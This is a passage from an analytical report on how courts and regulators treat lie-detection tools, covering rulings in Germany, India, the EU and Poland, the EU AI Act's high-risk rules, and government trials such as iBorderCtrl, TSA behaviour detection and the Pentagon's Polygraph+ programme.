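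A program that reads a statement and returns "deceptive, 0.8" would fail these standards because it doesn't test the rival explanations. It also typically applies a cutoff, while the court forbids experts to infer credibility from a set number of signs. A lack of signs of credibility doesn't prove a lie, since fear or forgetting can also cause their absence.

Suggestion is a harder problem because a child who sincerely believes an adult's false account isn't lying, and the court found no evidence that statements produced by suggestion differ in quality from true ones. If the words look the same, more training data of the same kind won't help a system tell them apart. An expert instead has to find out who first questioned the child, and how.

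The standards also require experts to name their methods, explain why they chose them and let other experts check how they reached their conclusions. Interviews should normally be recorded. Software could transcribe the recordings and list every difference between a witness's accounts, but the expert would still have to judge whether ordinary forgetting explains the differences.

Germany admits hand-scored content analysis of statements as evidence but excludes the polygraph. Content analysis is right about 70% of the time in research, which is no better than the polygraph does in experiments. A stronger justification for treating them differently is that a judge can read the statement and challenge the psychologist's reasoning step by step, which isn't possible with a polygraph chart or most neural networks.

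### India's limits on consent

In *Selvi* (2010), India's Supreme Court considered lie detection under the constitutional right against self-incrimination. The case concerned three techniques that police were using on people without their consent: the polygraph, a brain-wave test, and "narcoanalysis", in which an interviewer questions someone drugged with sodium pentothal.

Balakrishnan reasoned that forcing a person to take a polygraph or brain-wave test is like forcing that person to testify, because the tests reveal what the person knows about the facts in dispute. He rejected the government side's argument that the tests collect physical evidence since the person need not say anything. The court also found that compulsory testing violates mental privacy and personal liberty. It rejected the claim that the tests would reduce police brutality, because compulsory testing would replace one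 form of improper behaviour with another.

In India, a test is lawful if the person consents, but the result is still inadmissible. The court reasoned that even willing participants have no conscious control over their responses. Prosecutors may use other evidence that police find with the help of a voluntary test. The accused must have a lawyer and consent before a magistrate, and an independent agency such as a hospital must record the test.

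In 2023, police in Bihar told a judge hearing a bail application that they would give narcoanalysis to everyone accused over a woman's disappearance, and the judge accepted this. Justice Karol (2025), in *Amlesh Kumar Versus The State of Bihar*, set the order aside and ruled that neither a voluntary test report nor information found through it can be the sole basis for a conviction. An accused person may ask for the test when presenting a defence but has no absolute right to it, and the court must check that consent is free and safeguards are in place.

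The two judgments are not fully consistent. If the result is inadmissible, as *Selvi* holds, it is unclear what a defendant would gain by taking the test during the trial. Under the 2025 ruling, a report can't be the "sole" basis for a conviction, which could also suggest that it may be part of the basis, although the court quoted the earlier ban with approval.

Voice-stress and eye-tracking tools would probably face the same limits as the polygraph, since they also measure reactions that people don't fully control. The court's reasoning about conscious control applies less well to software that analyzes a freely written statement, because the writer chose the words. A defendant could still rely on the court's concerns about reliability and a fair trial.

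### Compulsory tests for released offenders in England and Wales

England and Wales require some people to take polygraph tests but bar the results from criminal trials against them. Under the Offender Management Act 2007, the terms of release for certain serious sexual offenders can include regular tests. Probation staff use the tests to monitor offenders' behaviour and decide how to supervise them. Parliament extended the scheme to terrorist offenders in 2021.

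Prosecutors may not use the person's physiological reactions or statements during the polygraph session as evidence in criminal proceedings against that person. Government policy is that failing a test doesn't by itself send anyone back to prison, but an admission during the session can, as can refusing the test or trying to cheat it. The police may also investigate what the person disclosed and look for other evidence.

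Such disclosures can make the scheme useful to probation staff even if the polygraph is not very accurate. The Act defines the examination as one that measures physiological reactions with approved equipment. The government might therefore be able to approve an eye-tracking device, but software that only analyses text seems to fall outside the definition.

### Psychological tests in an EU asylum case

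The EU's Court of Justice has considered expert assessments of whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth. In *F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal* (C-473/16), a Nigerian man told Hungarian officials that he feared persecution because he was gay. The officials found no basic contradictions in his account but rejected his claim after a psychologist's tests did not confirm his sexual orientation. The tests used inkblots, photographs of faces and a drawing he had to make of a person in the rain.

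The Court ruled in January 2018 that authorities may commission expert reports on an asylum claim, but may not treat them as binding or base a decision on them alone. The methods must be reliable enough by the standards of the international scientific community. The Court left national courts to assess reliability, but prohibited the use of these personality tests to judge sexual orientation because they intrude too deeply on private life. It also doubted that applicants consent freely when their future depends on cooperating.

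A credibility tool for asylum interviews would therefore need good validation and a caseworker who could disregard its score. The more intimate the subject, the harder it would be to justify, even with strong validation. (The AI Act adds separate requirements for such tools.)

### Poland's more permissive rule

Poland admits polygraph results more readily than these countries do. Since 2003 its Code of Criminal Procedure has expressly allowed an expert to measure a person's involuntary reactions if the person consents. Investigators can use these tests to narrow a group of suspects, and a court can consider the expert's opinion along with the other evidence. But the code forbids the polygraph during formal questioning, so an expert's examination can't replace a suspect's interview.

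Like New Mexico's rule, the Polish code sets no minimum accuracy. The code covers methods that record involuntary reactions, so a vendor of an eye-tracking test could argue that it already permits the product. The court would still have to decide how much weight to give the result.

### Which objections would better accuracy remove?

| Reason for excluding or restricting the result | Where it matters | Would better accuracy remove it? |
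|---|---|---|
| Research doesn't show that the method works on real cases | Germany, EU asylum cases | Yes, with strong independent field data |
| The judge can't check how the examiner or program reached the result | Germany | No, unless the method also became easier to examine |
| The result only supports a party's own witness | Canada | No |
| Judges and jurors can assess honesty without an expert | Canada | Possibly, if the tool clearly outperformed them at trial |
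| The person didn't consent | India | No |
| The person can't control the reactions, even after consenting | India, Austria | No |
| The test intrudes too far on private life | India, EU asylum cases | No |
| A statute bars the result from criminal proceedings | England and Wales | No, Parliament would have to change it |

More accurate lie detectors could strengthen the privacy objections. The German court let defendants consent to testing partly because the polygraph can't see into anyone's mind. A machine that could do so reliably would reopen the dignity argument that the court set aside in 1998.

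## What European law requires of police, border and court systems

Police and border guards may want to use lie detectors even in countries whose courts refuse to hear the results. The EU's AI Act lets them use AI versions but classes most of these as high-risk. Being listed as high-risk doesn't make a tool lawful, because the entries for policing and migration apply only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other EU or national law. German courts can therefore go on refusing polygraph evidence.

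### The entries that matter

The high-risk uses are in a list reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. Five entries are most relevant to judging honesty:

- Point 6(b) covers AI systems that police and other law enforcement authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools".
- Point 7(a) covers the same tools in migration, asylum and border control.
- Point 6(c) covers systems that help police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence.
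- Point 7(c) covers systems that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including the reliability of the evidence.
- Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

The main guide to these entries is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Even the final version won't be binding, as the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) makes clear. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. A buyer who relies on one of the draft's examples should check that the final text keeps it.

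The draft's list of tools similar to polygraphs includes voice stress analysis, eye-tracking, pupil measurement, brain imaging, and software that interprets body language, speech cues or micro-expressions (very brief facial movements). For border control, it adds thermal imaging and interview platforms that combine several signals.

Neither list mentions software that judges only the words of a written statement. For police this rarely matters, because point 6(c) covers tools that assess a witness's credibility by checking whether statements are consistent and fit the verified facts. But the European Commission limits point 6(c) to open investigations and prosecutions, so software that screens theft reports for false ones before anyone opens an investigation could fall outside both entries.

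Point 8(a) covers a lie detector that a judge, or someone acting on the court's behalf, runs on a witness's statement, because the software would be helping to interpret the facts. It doesn't cover the same program when a lawyer for one side uses it, since that lawyer isn't a judicial authority.

Some government users also fall outside the police entries. Under the draft, whether an agency counts as law enforcement depends on what it is doing, so a customs office counts when it investigates smuggling as a crime but not when it runs routine import checks. The Act doesn't apply at all to systems used exclusively for national security. An intelligence service could therefore screen its staff with an AI lie detector built only for that purpose without meeting any of these requirements.

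### Why small tasks and human decisions rarely help

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. It never exempts a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate them individually.

The European Commission gives two reasons why a lie detector can't use this exemption. First, software that assesses a suspect's credibility from their face is profiling the suspect. Second, a credibility indicator on a border guard's screen directly influences how the guard handles a traveller, so it is neither procedural nor preparatory, even if the agency calls it "supplementary".

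In asylum work, software can be exempt if it only highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's two statements, but it loses the exemption if it labels a difference a credibility concern or suggests a follow-up question. A maker also can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into one module that extracts facial movements and another that scores them, because the Commission would assess them together.

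Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't change the classification either, because classification depends on the maker's intended purpose, which is still to detect lies. The draft adds that officials may rely too heavily on the output. Human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems, so providing it doesn't excuse a maker from the others.

### What the maker must show

The Act calls the maker a "provider" and the organisation that uses the system a "deployer". The provider has most of the duties before a system goes on sale.

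**Risk management** is the first requirement, under Article 9. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to people's rights, including risks from misuse, then reduce them and judge whether what remains is acceptable. With a lie detector, for example, officers might treat a truthful person as a liar, or use a tool tested on adults to question a child. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

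Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the system's intended setting. This is probably the hardest requirement for a lie detector to meet. Few of the studies that Loconte and colleagues reviewed had clear, verifiable ground truth, and most covered only English. A provider selling to a border agency would need data on people like the travellers it screens, in their languages, with independent knowledge of who lied.

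Checking for bias may require sensitive information, such as ethnicity. A new Article 4a lets providers use this information when it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer have a reason to keep it.

The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, along with known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the provider must also report how the system performs for particular groups. A provider that has tested its system only on native speakers could therefore find it hard to sell honestly to an asylum agency.

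Article 12 requires the system to **log** events automatically while it runs. Deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs could help a suspect, for example by showing that police ran the test three times and reported only the third result. But the Act doesn't automatically give the defence a copy.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it properly. They must be able to understand its limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay alert to the danger of over-relying on it. The article doesn't require an experiment showing that officers catch the system's errors, which is a serious omission for a tool whose errors are hard to see.

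Finally, the provider must register a high-risk system in an EU database. Registrations for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that the public can't read. A lawyer whose client failed an AI lie-detector test therefore can't look up the product there.

Public agencies must also assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must assign trained people to oversee it. The Act generally requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, although police follow separate data protection rules on this. Someone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, subject to exceptions in other laws.

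A police force that adopts a general chatbot to judge witness statements changes the chatbot's intended purpose, and so becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have to supply documentation and technical help, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The police force might then have to prove that the training data was suitable without being able to see it.

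### No minimum accuracy

Under the requirement reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy and perform consistently. The requirement sets no minimum figure and doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use. A company could truthfully declare that its border tool is 75% accurate even if almost all the travellers it flagged were telling the truth.

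Recital 74 in the Act's preamble ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider could argue that its lie detector is accurate enough because it is as good as any on the market. A regulator could reply that when the state of the art is poor, the purpose matters more, and no existing tool is accurate enough to influence an asylum decision. The regulator's reading fits better with Article 9, which requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. But the provider first decides whether its system is accurate enough, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

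There is a reasonable case for not setting a single minimum accuracy figure, because Annex III covers uses as different as exam marking and emergency calls. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually provide suitable standards. Still, lawmakers could have set limits for particular uses, or at least required separate figures for sensitivity and false positives.

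### The maker usually checks itself

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III carry out their own conformity assessment. These points include all the police, border and court entries listed above. The procedure, reproduced in DATUREX's *Annex VI* (2024), has three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
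2. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies.
3. It verifies that the design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation.

No outsider has to rerun the accuracy test before the provider signs a declaration of compliance and applies the CE marking. For such a product, the marking means only that the provider has declared that it complies. National authorities can investigate later, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through them.

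The rule is stricter for point 1, which covers biometrics, including emotion recognition. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (official technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise an outside assessor must examine the documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the assessor is a public supervisory authority.

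The legal requirements therefore depend largely on whether a lie detector is also an emotion recognition system. The Act's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), includes "intentions", and an intention to deceive seems to fit. But the European Commission's draft says that polygraphs have a different purpose from emotion recognition and may fall under point 1 if they use an emotion such as fear as a sign of lying. The draft also says that border systems that qualify as biometric will undergo an outside assessment, but it doesn't mention the alternative for providers that apply the standards.

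If regulators follow this part of the draft closely, they could end up checking the least explainable products most lightly. A voice-stress product openly designed to detect fear would need an outside assessment until standards are available, but a neural network trained directly on labelled lies might not need one, because nobody, including its maker, knows whether it is detecting fear. The broader reading of "intentions" avoids this problem, at least for tools that use biometric data, and the Commission could adopt it in the final guidelines.

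Text tools would still not need outside assessment. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend that requirement to any of the other high-risk uses by delegated act, without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors. The official list of assessors' specialities, added in July 2026, still includes only biometric systems among the Annex III uses.

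### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

A provider that follows the standards can presume that it meets the requirements they cover. The regulation calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but the new date applies even if they aren't. If they are late again, providers will have to interpret phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" themselves. General standards for all high-risk AI may not help much with this, since they are unlikely to limit how many truthful travellers a lie detector can flag.

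Under the amended Article 111, a system that went on sale or into use before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Under the grace period as explained in the regulation's preamble, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model without further certification. A company that sold one border kiosk in November 2027 could therefore sell identical kiosks to other agencies for more than two and a half years before the requirements applied. Products sold only to private firms have no final date for compliance. Frequent updates may limit this loophole, since retraining a model could well count as a significant change, but that also gives companies a reason to leave a poor model unchanged.

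### Five invented systems

The table applies the Act and the draft guidelines to five imaginary products. "Outside" means the product needs an outside assessment until its provider can fully apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications.

| System | High-risk? | Entry | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border kiosk that scores travellers' faces and voices for deception | Yes | 7(a), probably also 1(c) on emotion recognition | Probably outside |
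| Police transcription software that flags changes in tone | No, if it does nothing more | None | Nobody |
| Asylum software that rates the plausibility of a written account | Yes | 7(c) | The provider |
| Lawyer's app that scores a witness's answers, from a transcript | Probably not | None | Nobody |
| The same app, using voice or video | Probably | 1(c) | Probably outside |
| Car insurer's voice check on people making claims | Probably | 1(c) | Probably outside |

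The kiosk, which resembles the EU-funded research project iBorderCtrl, would be high-risk even if it only sent people to an officer for more questions. The European Commission warns that software predicting future crimes from a traveller's gaze or speech may fall under the Act's ban on certain crime predictions. A general trustworthiness score used for migrants across different settings could amount to banned social scoring.

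The transcription software is closest to the boundary. It would fall under point 1(c) if it marked that a suspect became nervous, because that infers an emotion, whereas marking that the suspect began speaking faster only describes the sound. Its advertising also matters, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales material. A vendor that tells police the tone flags help them catch liars will have trouble arguing that the product isn't a lie detector.

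The asylum software matches an example in the draft, a system that assesses "the plausibility of personal narratives" and gives the examiner credibility signals. Its provider can assess the software without outside help, although a mistake could send someone back to persecution. Separately, the Court of Justice bars officials from basing an asylum decision on an expert report alone. This rule gives some protection, since officials would presumably have to treat a software score at least as cautiously.

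Suppose the lawyer uses the app during a deposition, the recorded questioning of a witness before trial. If the app analyzes only the transcript, no Annex III entry clearly applies. The lawyer could then include the score in a written argument to the judge, although the app would have been high-risk if the judge had run it to get the same score. The court's own rules of evidence would then be the main protection.

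Point 5(c) doesn't cover the car insurer, because it applies only to risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The exception for detecting financial fraud wouldn't help the insurer, because it belongs to the entry on credit scores. The voice check is high-risk only if it counts as emotion recognition, which a system that looks for stress almost certainly does. If it does, Article 50 already generally requires the insurer to tell callers about it. An insurer that analyzed typed claims instead would probably avoid both the high-risk rules and the duty to tell callers, but data protection law would still apply.

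### Should the EU have banned these tools?

Access Now, European Digital Rights and other rights groups campaigned for much wider bans while lawmakers were negotiating the Act. They argued that emotion recognition and AI lie detection lack a sound scientific basis, and that using them on migrants threatens dignity, equal treatment and the right to seek asylum. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final Act kept the ban only in workplaces and education.

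The Act's preamble supports the groups' scientific argument, and documenting a tool that detects fear can't make it detect lies. An asylum seeker may also have good reasons to fear officials.

Supporters of regulated use can answer that a ban would also exclude a future tool that worked well. A ban in the AI Act would not cover hand-scored polygraphs or officers' own unreliable hunches. The Act also requires evidence of a kind that police buyers have rarely had to demand, and any country that distrusts the tools can still prohibit them. These are good arguments for allowing properly tested tools, but they assume that the testing will be done.

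The Act as it stands gives little assurance that these tools are accurate enough for deciding whom to believe. It lets many providers choose their own thresholds and approve their own results, and it keeps police and border registrations out of public view. The Commission could fix part of this without a ban by requiring outside assessment for every tool under points 6(b) and 7(a), and for text software that judges credibility under points 6(c) and 7(c). Providers with convincing field data would lose some time and money, while those without it would have to justify their tools' accuracy to an independent assessor.

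## What government trials and commercial use have shown

Governments have tried lie detection on travellers, benefit claimants and their own staff, often without good evidence beforehand that it worked. Few have published error rates. Companies now sell similar tools to lawyers and employers, relying mostly on their own tests as evidence.

### iBorderCtrl

iBorderCtrl was a research project that tried out automated interviews for people entering the EU by land. It ran from September 2016 to August 2019, and the EU paid the full cost of €4.5 million, according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*. Travellers would upload their documents from home and answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. Software would score their faces for deception and combine the result with other checks into a risk score, which a real guard would see at the border.

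The lie detector came from the Silent Talker team at Manchester Metropolitan University. Janet Rothwell, who trained the original version, told MIT Technology Review that it never exceeded 80% accuracy while she worked on it and failed if someone wore glasses.

*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes how the team tested the software on 32 volunteers before the border pilots. Some played honest travellers, while others received a false identity and packed a suitcase that included soap powder standing in for drugs. All answered 13 questions, such as what was in the suitcase. Twenty-two volunteers were men, and 22 were white Europeans.

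The researchers trained the software on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one liar and one truthful person. They did this nine times. On average the software was right 73.7% of the time about the liars and 75.6% of the time about the truthful people.

These averages are very uncertain. The software's score on individual liars ranged from 10% to 100%, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 47% to 100%. The results are therefore consistent with the software doing no better than chance on liars.

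When the researchers let the same people appear in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to about 95%. The software had presumably learned how those particular people looked when they played their parts. The dataset's 86,586 data points came from only 32 people.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also worked out what the reported accuracy would mean at a border. If 50 of 1,000 travellers were lying, the software would flag about 37 of the liars and 232 honest travellers. Most flagged travellers would be lying only if at least a quarter of all travellers lied.

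They also question whether the cameras were fast enough. Researchers usually film micro-expressions at about 200 frames a second, but iBorderCtrl used 30. This criticism is weaker than the others, because Silent Talker's makers say it looks for facial movements of all kinds, many of them slower.

The pilots took place at Hungary's border with Serbia, Latvia's with Russia and Greece's with North Macedonia. For nine months, travellers there could volunteer for the interview, according to Novara Media's *AI Border Guards are Being Tested at the Edge of Fortress Europe* (2019). The project's final summary, in CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, says the work "validated the basic concept" but gives no accuracy figures. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still could not get the documents describing the pilots' results.

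Those documents may not contain a useful sensitivity figure. Smugglers are unlikely to volunteer for a lie detector test, and unless the researchers asked some travellers to lie, they could not have known who was lying. They could have estimated the false positive rate more easily, since nearly all the volunteers were probably honest.

The European Commission first promoted iBorderCtrl as a success story, then stressed that it was only research. Johansson (2020), the home affairs commissioner, wrote in answer to a parliamentary question that deception detection was one of several components studied. But a project document that AlgorithmWatch obtained describes a system designed to be deployed quickly once the funding ended. A later EU project, TRESSPASS, included a module that searched interview videos for signs of insincerity or nervousness.

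### Breyer's suit for the documents

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked the EU's research agency for iBorderCtrl's documents. In January 2019 the agency released some and withheld the rest, mainly to protect the participants' commercial interests, and Breyer sued.

The EU General Court (2021) ruled partly in Patrick Breyer's favour. *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt, explains that the agency had not properly considered his request for the documents on the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out. But the court let the agency keep the commercially sensitive parts secret, and Breyer says these included information on false positives and the risk of discrimination.

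Breyer appealed, arguing that the public needed to check whether the technology was reliable. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023, although it found two mistakes in the lower court's reasoning:

- The General Court had thought it helped that EU institutions and national governments could ask for the results. The Court of Justice pointed out that they would have to keep the information confidential, so this did nothing for the public.
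- The General Court had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights. A duty to respect rights doesn't show that anyone did so, and can't justify refusing documents that might reveal whether they had.

Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the General Court had not needed those arguments to reach its decision.

Breyer has published about 45 of the documents, many of them heavily blacked out. In *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, he interprets the judgment to mean that a research project's results are not automatically trade secrets. That could help with future requests, but the judgment didn't lead to the release of iBorderCtrl's error rates. A company has a fair interest in hiding its source code, but error rates reveal little about how a product works. A public buyer would do better to require their publication in the contract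 than to rely on a later lawsuit.

### AVATAR and other American border projects

Researchers at the University of Arizona developed the AVATAR kiosk with funding from US agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. Its virtual border guard asks questions while sensors record the traveller's face, body and voice. The researchers tested it in US airports and at the southern US border, and in 2012 they tried an early version with border guards from several EU countries.

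In the laboratory work, researchers assigned volunteers to be guilty or innocent, and the guilty ones committed a mock crime. Volunteers could earn substantial bonuses if professional interviewers believed them. This was more realistic than having people recite a false identity, but the volunteers still risked losing only a bonus. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik write that little is known about the outcomes of the border trials.

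The developers nevertheless founded a company, Discern Science, to sell a version of the kiosk to airports. HSToday's *AI Lie Detector Developed for Airport Security* reports the company's hope that the kiosk will outperform human guards. The company claims about 85% accuracy, but no independent group had replicated this by 2020. It told buyers on its website that its algorithms were "scientifically proven", while its own researcher Judee Burgoon told MIT Technology Review that anyone offering "a straight-out lie detector is a charlatan".

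The Department of Homeland Security also tried to build its own system, called Future Attribute Screening Technology. It was supposed to recognise criminal intentions from eye and body movements, and an early version had people stand on a video-game balance board. The department ended the programme in 2011. Researchers told MIT Technology Review that officials had never agreed on whether to look for micro-expressions.

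### Behaviour detection at US airports

The most expensive American programme used people instead of software. From 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) stationed officers at airports to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, and to send suspicious ones for extra screening. In November 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme.

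In a 2011 validation study, the Department of Homeland Security compared passengers whom TSA officers had picked out with passengers chosen at random, and concluded that the officers found more high-risk people than random selection did. The GAO rejected this conclusion because some of the data were unreliable and the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random. They may well have searched those passengers less carefully, expecting to find nothing.

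The GAO also cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better. It recommended that the TSA limit spending on the programme until it had scientific evidence for the signs its officers used.

The TSA shortened its list of signs and assembled 178 sources to support them. In 2017 the GAO reviewed all the sources and found that 175 did not provide valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support. Many were news articles and opinion pieces. By then the TSA had begun moving its specialist officers into ordinary screening jobs.

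The GAO's findings concern human observers, and face-reading software might detect things they miss. Showing that would require a better study than the TSA's, in which the people searching or questioning passengers don't know which ones the software flagged.

### Voice analysis of British benefit claimants

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested voice analysis on benefit claimants for three years. The software used Layered Voice Analysis, the technology that caught few liars in the Oklahoma jail study. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that the department spent £2.4 million and then concluded that the tool wasn't useful. They also cite the linguists Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, who examined the technology and found no scientific support for its maker's claims.

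The department deserves credit for dropping the tool after a poor trial, but the linguists' findings were available early enough for it to have avoided much of the spending. Benefit offices should also be careful about counting savings from abandoned claims as a success. Some people who drop their claims after hearing that a computer will analyze their voices may have been entitled to the benefit.

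### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The largest current government project is in the United States. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government, wants $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector*, reports that the request starts with $6.42 million in 2027. The money would pay for automated scoring and "standoff sensing", which takes readings from a person's body without attaching anything to it. The agency wants to use the results to vet staff and find "insider threats".

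The programme follows several years of tests. Stanciuc reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit commissioned two prototypes in 2023. One is from Presage Technologies, which says it can measure a person's pulse and breathing with an ordinary camera. The other, from Altec Research, tracks head movement, skin temperature and facial pores. According to the Potomac Officers Club, universities were to evaluate the prototypes.

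The Pentagon has also tested EyeDetect. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces this work through budget documents. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency was trying the test on people in specialised training, with "mixed results". The Pentagon then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a new scoring algorithm, Congress added $3 million, and Texas A&M University took on field trials. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) told Biometric Update that it expected to give the results to decision makers. Mixed results can justify more research, but outsiders can't tell whether these do without the error rates.

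#### The criticism

Experts quoted in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, were sceptical of the new programme. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University said that "if you know how it works, you can beat it". Kyri Kotsoglou, a law professor at Northumbria University, called it a misguided attempt to reduce something complex to something tangible. Marion Oswald, also a law professor, feared agencies would use the technology more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool.

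The polygraph's main weakness is that the agency has to infer a lie from signs such as a racing heart, and remote sensing doesn't change that. A camera that measured heart rate perfectly would only match a sensor on the skin, and remote sensing could even add errors, for example if the person moves or the light changes. It might make testing more comfortable, and automated scoring might make it more consistent. But a camera could also be used to test people without their knowledge, which is much harder to do with a blood-pressure cuff.

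In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and a laser method of measuring heart rate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth*, the group found most of these methods unproven for detecting deception and none of them mature. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, but what they measure is still only weakly linked to lying.

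#### What the agency has ruled out

Presentation slides from the programme described AI tools that would estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When a reporter asked about the tools, DCSA said in a statement on 30 September 2026 that its current research does not include generative AI, large language models, facial expression coding, micro-expression analysis or voice analysis (Sternstein, 2026, *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*). The agency added that it would keep monitoring such methods for possible later use.

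The agency's statement did not address the other kinds of AI model described in the slides, which would search spoken and written language for "deceptive speech". A program can classify text without being a large language model, as most of the text software in Loconte and colleagues' review did. The agency also ruled out reading facial expressions, but not using a camera to measure pulse or skin temperature from someone's face, as the two prototypes do.

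As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of Congress approving the funding or of accuracy results for the prototypes. Before approving the funding, Congress could ask for the prototypes' false positive rates on truthful employees and a promise that nobody will be scanned without being told.

### Why vetting escapes the usual limits

The rules on expert evidence don't apply to security clearance decisions, which aren't trials. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act exempts government employers, and the EU's workplace ban doesn't bind American agencies. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance. Judges have since generally refused to review whether an agency was right to deny one, though they may hear some constitutional claims.

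People who fail a polygraph have some protection. The examiner usually asks for an explanation first. If that doesn't settle the matter, the agency may repeat the test or give a current clearance holder only conditional access to secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). Federal clearance guidelines forbid agencies to take adverse action based solely on an examiner's reading of the charts. Under a 1995 executive order, someone denied a clearance can generally get written reasons, reply to them and appeal.

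These protections are weakest for job applicants. An agency can stop considering an applicant without formally denying a clearance, which may leave nothing to appeal. In a Defense One (2025) commentary, a writer familiar with the process describes agencies halting clearances after people reacted strongly to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, even though nobody documented anything disqualifying. Others, the writer says, volunteered minor matters, such as drug use decades earlier, because the examiner said the chart looked odd. The agency can then cite the admission instead of the chart.

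The rules are less clear for newer tools. Biometric Update notes that no federal vetting directive authorises using eye-movement scores to decide on clearances, so an employee could argue that an agency may not use them at all. But the rule against relying solely on the charts refers to the polygraph, so the employee might not be able to invoke it if an agency did use EyeDetect.

### Do the tests deter spies and prompt admissions?

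Agencies defend the polygraph mainly by pointing to what people admit. In one year around 2011, the Defense Department gave 43,434 polygraph tests, most of them to screen staff. It recorded 3,903 admissions of misconduct, ranging from small security lapses to serious felonies. According to the department's study, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, most of this information "would not have been known" without the polygraph.

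That is about nine admissions for every 100 tests, and some of them surely mattered. But the total doesn't show how many were serious, or how many people would have admitted the same things in a careful interview. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has given about 1,200 polygraph tests, says in Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* that more people confessed to him before he attached the sensors than after, and he thinks prompting such confessions is what the polygraph does best.

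His experience fits the experiment in which students confessed far more often when connected to a fake lie detector. The JASON scientists made the same point about voice-stress analysis, joking that a cardboard box covered in foil could also make people more truthful and would be far cheaper. So the agencies are probably right that the tests prompt admissions, but this only justifies paying for a more convincing machine, not a more accurate one. An agency could measure the effect by randomly assigning applicants to a polygraph or a thorough interview and comparing what each group admitted.

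There is much less evidence on deterrence, because nobody can count the spies who never applied. *DIA to Expand and Outsource Polygraph Screening*, from the campaign site AntiPolygraph.org, cites Ana Montes, a Cuban spy at the Defense Intelligence Agency whom polygraph screening neither caught nor deterred. Her case shows the danger of trusting someone because they passed, though a single case can't show that the tests deter nobody.

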